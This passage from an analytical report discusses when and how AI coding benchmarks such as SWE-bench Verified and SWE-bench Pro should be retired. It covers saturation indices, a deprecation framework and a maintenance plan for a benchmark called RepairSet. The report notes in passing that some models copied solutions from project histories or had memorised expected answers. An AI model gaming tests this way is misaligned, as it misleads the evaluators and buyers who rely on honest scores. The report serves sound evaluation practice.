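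Later scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. Vals AI, an outside testing company, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page on 1 September 2026. If Vals AI used all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have learned the expected answers in training, as OpenAI's second reason would suggest. The flaws may also have been less serious than the auditors thought, or someone may have repaired the tests. The next two models scored above 96%, and Vals AI has archived the benchmark because it no longer separates the best models.

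One of the benchmark's creators objected on Hacker News that a model below the top score still has room to improve. That is a fair response to concerns about saturation and a reason to keep the benchmark for weaker models, but it does not address contamination, which can affect weaker models as well. The outside evidence supports OpenAI's decision to stop using SWE-bench Verified to compare leading models, but it does not show how much of the problem came from faulty tests and how much from leaked answers.

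The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also supported the replacement, announcing in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would use the new test. The test's faults therefore cannot be blamed on OpenAI's advice alone.

OpenAI clearly had something to gain from dropping SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on it, against 64 to 84 on other tests. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July, around the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

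But the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, after finding that some models copied the solution from a project's history. It switched to a test called DeepSWE, and Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Because an outside firm made the same decision first, and for a different reason, self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Artificial Analysis soon dropped DeepSWE too, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three other tests for version 2.1 of the index.

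A developer whose models are tested on a benchmark should be free to audit it, because few others would pay for thousands of expert reviews, but it should not decide alone when to retire the benchmark. OpenAI had no formal power to retire either test, but its advice was influential because buyers and journalists follow its scores. It could make its advice easier to check by publishing a verdict on every task and letting outsiders audit the tasks that its competitors' models fail.

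### When scores stop separating the best systems

Saturation is probably the most common reason to retire a benchmark, but people often use the word loosely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best systems' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that seems reachable. The paper examines 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from developers' reports and widely cited papers.

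Their index uses the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅. They divide the gap between the two by its standard error to get a ratio *R*:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level and 14 reached 0.9.

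These counts depend heavily on how the standard error is calculated. It ordinarily shrinks as the number of tasks, *n*, grows, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of *n* in place of *n* so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose five agents score between 65% and 73% on the 300 tasks of RepairSet. Their formula calculates the error as if the test had about 17 tasks and gives an index of 0.77, which counts as high saturation. With all 300 tasks, the index is 0.01.

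When they made the same change in their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The example also shows that a benchmark can get a high index even when its best score is far below 100%, because the researchers use the best score to date as the ceiling. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether to retire one.

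When the researchers analysed all the factors together, a benchmark's age and number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of tasks is partly built into the index, because a test with more tasks has a smaller standard error. The effect of age is modest. Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the simple trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

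The researchers also found no sign that keeping test questions private delays saturation, and they advise authors not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Their advice to set the conditions for revision or retirement while designing the benchmark has a firmer basis, because a builder that sets them before seeing any scores cannot choose them to protect its own product.

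### Criteria and steps for retirement

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose seven reasons for withdrawing a benchmark:

- **Saturation.** The best scores are so close to the ceiling that further gains reveal little.
- **Contamination.** Models have memorised test material.
- **Statistical bias.** An uneven mix of answers lets a model score well without the intended skill.
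- **Many wrong answers.** One review found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and in 57% of those it analysed on virology.
- **An obsolete task.** Nobody needs the tested skill any more, or systems have effectively mastered it.
- **Outdated assumptions.** The test simplifies the work in a way that no longer fits how people use AI.
- **Changed meanings.** Words or labels in the test have come to mean something else.

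They set no thresholds and compare the list to case law that grows with experience. This flexibility is sensible for a general guide, but it would let a builder like Tern decide when a fault is serious enough to act on.

Withdrawing a benchmark takes three steps. First, the maintainer or an outside body checks the benchmark against the criteria and decides whether to withdraw all of it or only part. A report then gives the reasons, the timetable, any alternative and advice on how to read old scores. Finally, the notice appears wherever the benchmark was published, and important users hear about it directly.

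An outside body, such as a government agency or an industry group, can retire a benchmark if the maintainer refuses to or has disappeared. In one of the paper's scenarios, a university group runs out of money and does not answer a safety institute's request, so the institute withdraws the benchmark. Developers can appeal, and independent experts review the decision. Giving an outside body this power would prevent a company from keeping a test in use because it favors the company's product, but the outside body would need staff who understand the test.

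Nobody has tried the full process. San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate it with partly fictional reports, one of which sets a six-month deadline, starting in May 2025, for users of the original SWE-bench to move to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified nine months after that fictional announcement. It gave reasons and named a replacement, as the framework requires, but offered no transition period or appeal.

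### A sample maintenance plan

TeamBench has a published plan that a benchmark builder could start from. Seven of its 12 authors have a Google affiliation, and Google's models are among the 13 tested, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first. The plan lists six features of the first release, including public code, hidden tasks, numbered versions and a place to report faults. Five more are due in the next release, among them monthly new tasks and a set that human experts have checked. The plan names no responsible person, review date, funding source or condition for retiring the benchmark.

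The plan below adds these for RepairSet. Tern would publish it before the first ranking.

| Clause | What Tern promises | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Named roles | Tern's engineer keeps the software running. An outside error reviewer judges reports of faults. A university host publishes the scores and decides on retirement. Each role has a named person and a deputy. | Judgement |
| Review dates | On the first of March, June, September and December, the host reruns ten agents, and three engineers check 60 randomly chosen tasks. | Evidence that six months can be too long (SWE-bench Pro); judgement on the dates |
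| Blind review | The engineers judge each test before they learn which repairs it accepted. | Indirect evidence (TeamBench) |
| Correction | The error reviewer answers every report within 30 days. If more than three of the 60 tasks are faulty, the host suspends the ranking until engineers have checked them all. | Evidence that early error estimates can be too low (SWE-bench Verified); judgement on both limits |
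| Retirement | The host retires the test if the best score is above 90% and the top five agents are too close to separate at two reviews in a row, or if agents do much worse on newly written tasks of equal difficulty. | Evidence that saturation and contamination occur; judgement on the limits |
| Notice | The host gives three months' notice, explains how to read old scores and hears appeals. | Judgement, following San Joaquin and colleagues |
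| Reserve fund | Tern pays the host one year's costs in advance. | Judgement; evidence only for part of the cost |
| Transfer | If Tern misses two reviews, stops paying or changes owner, the host receives the name, tasks and code. | Judgement |

The evidence for blind review comes from a check of TeamBench's automatic grader, in which three AI models judged whether each of 285 attempts had succeeded. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' agreement with one another was 0.74 when they could see the grader's verdict and 0.07 when they could not. Human engineers may be less easily swayed, but OpenAI took a similar precaution in its audit of SWE-bench Pro by having reviewers form their own view before they saw the software's analysis.

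If 5% of the tasks are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty task. The host can use standard errors to help decide when to retire the benchmark. On 300 tasks with scores near 90%, two agents must differ by about five points before the host can be reasonably sure which is better.

The reserve is based on rough assumptions. Ten agents making three attempts at each task produce 9,000 runs, which would cost about $1,450 at TeamBench's average price. Having three engineers each spend half an hour on each of 60 tasks would cost $9,000 at $100 an hour. Four such reviews, plus one day a week of maintenance at the same rate, come to about $82,000 a year. Even if each run cost five times as much, labor would still account for most of the total.

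The host would also have to agree to take on the work. A university may not want responsibility for a commercial benchmark, or it may hope for other funding from Tern, which would weaken its independence. Tern should therefore sign the transfer agreement and pay the reserve before it publishes any scores. If it cannot find a suitable host, it could still publish RepairSet as a test of its own agent, without ranking its competitors.
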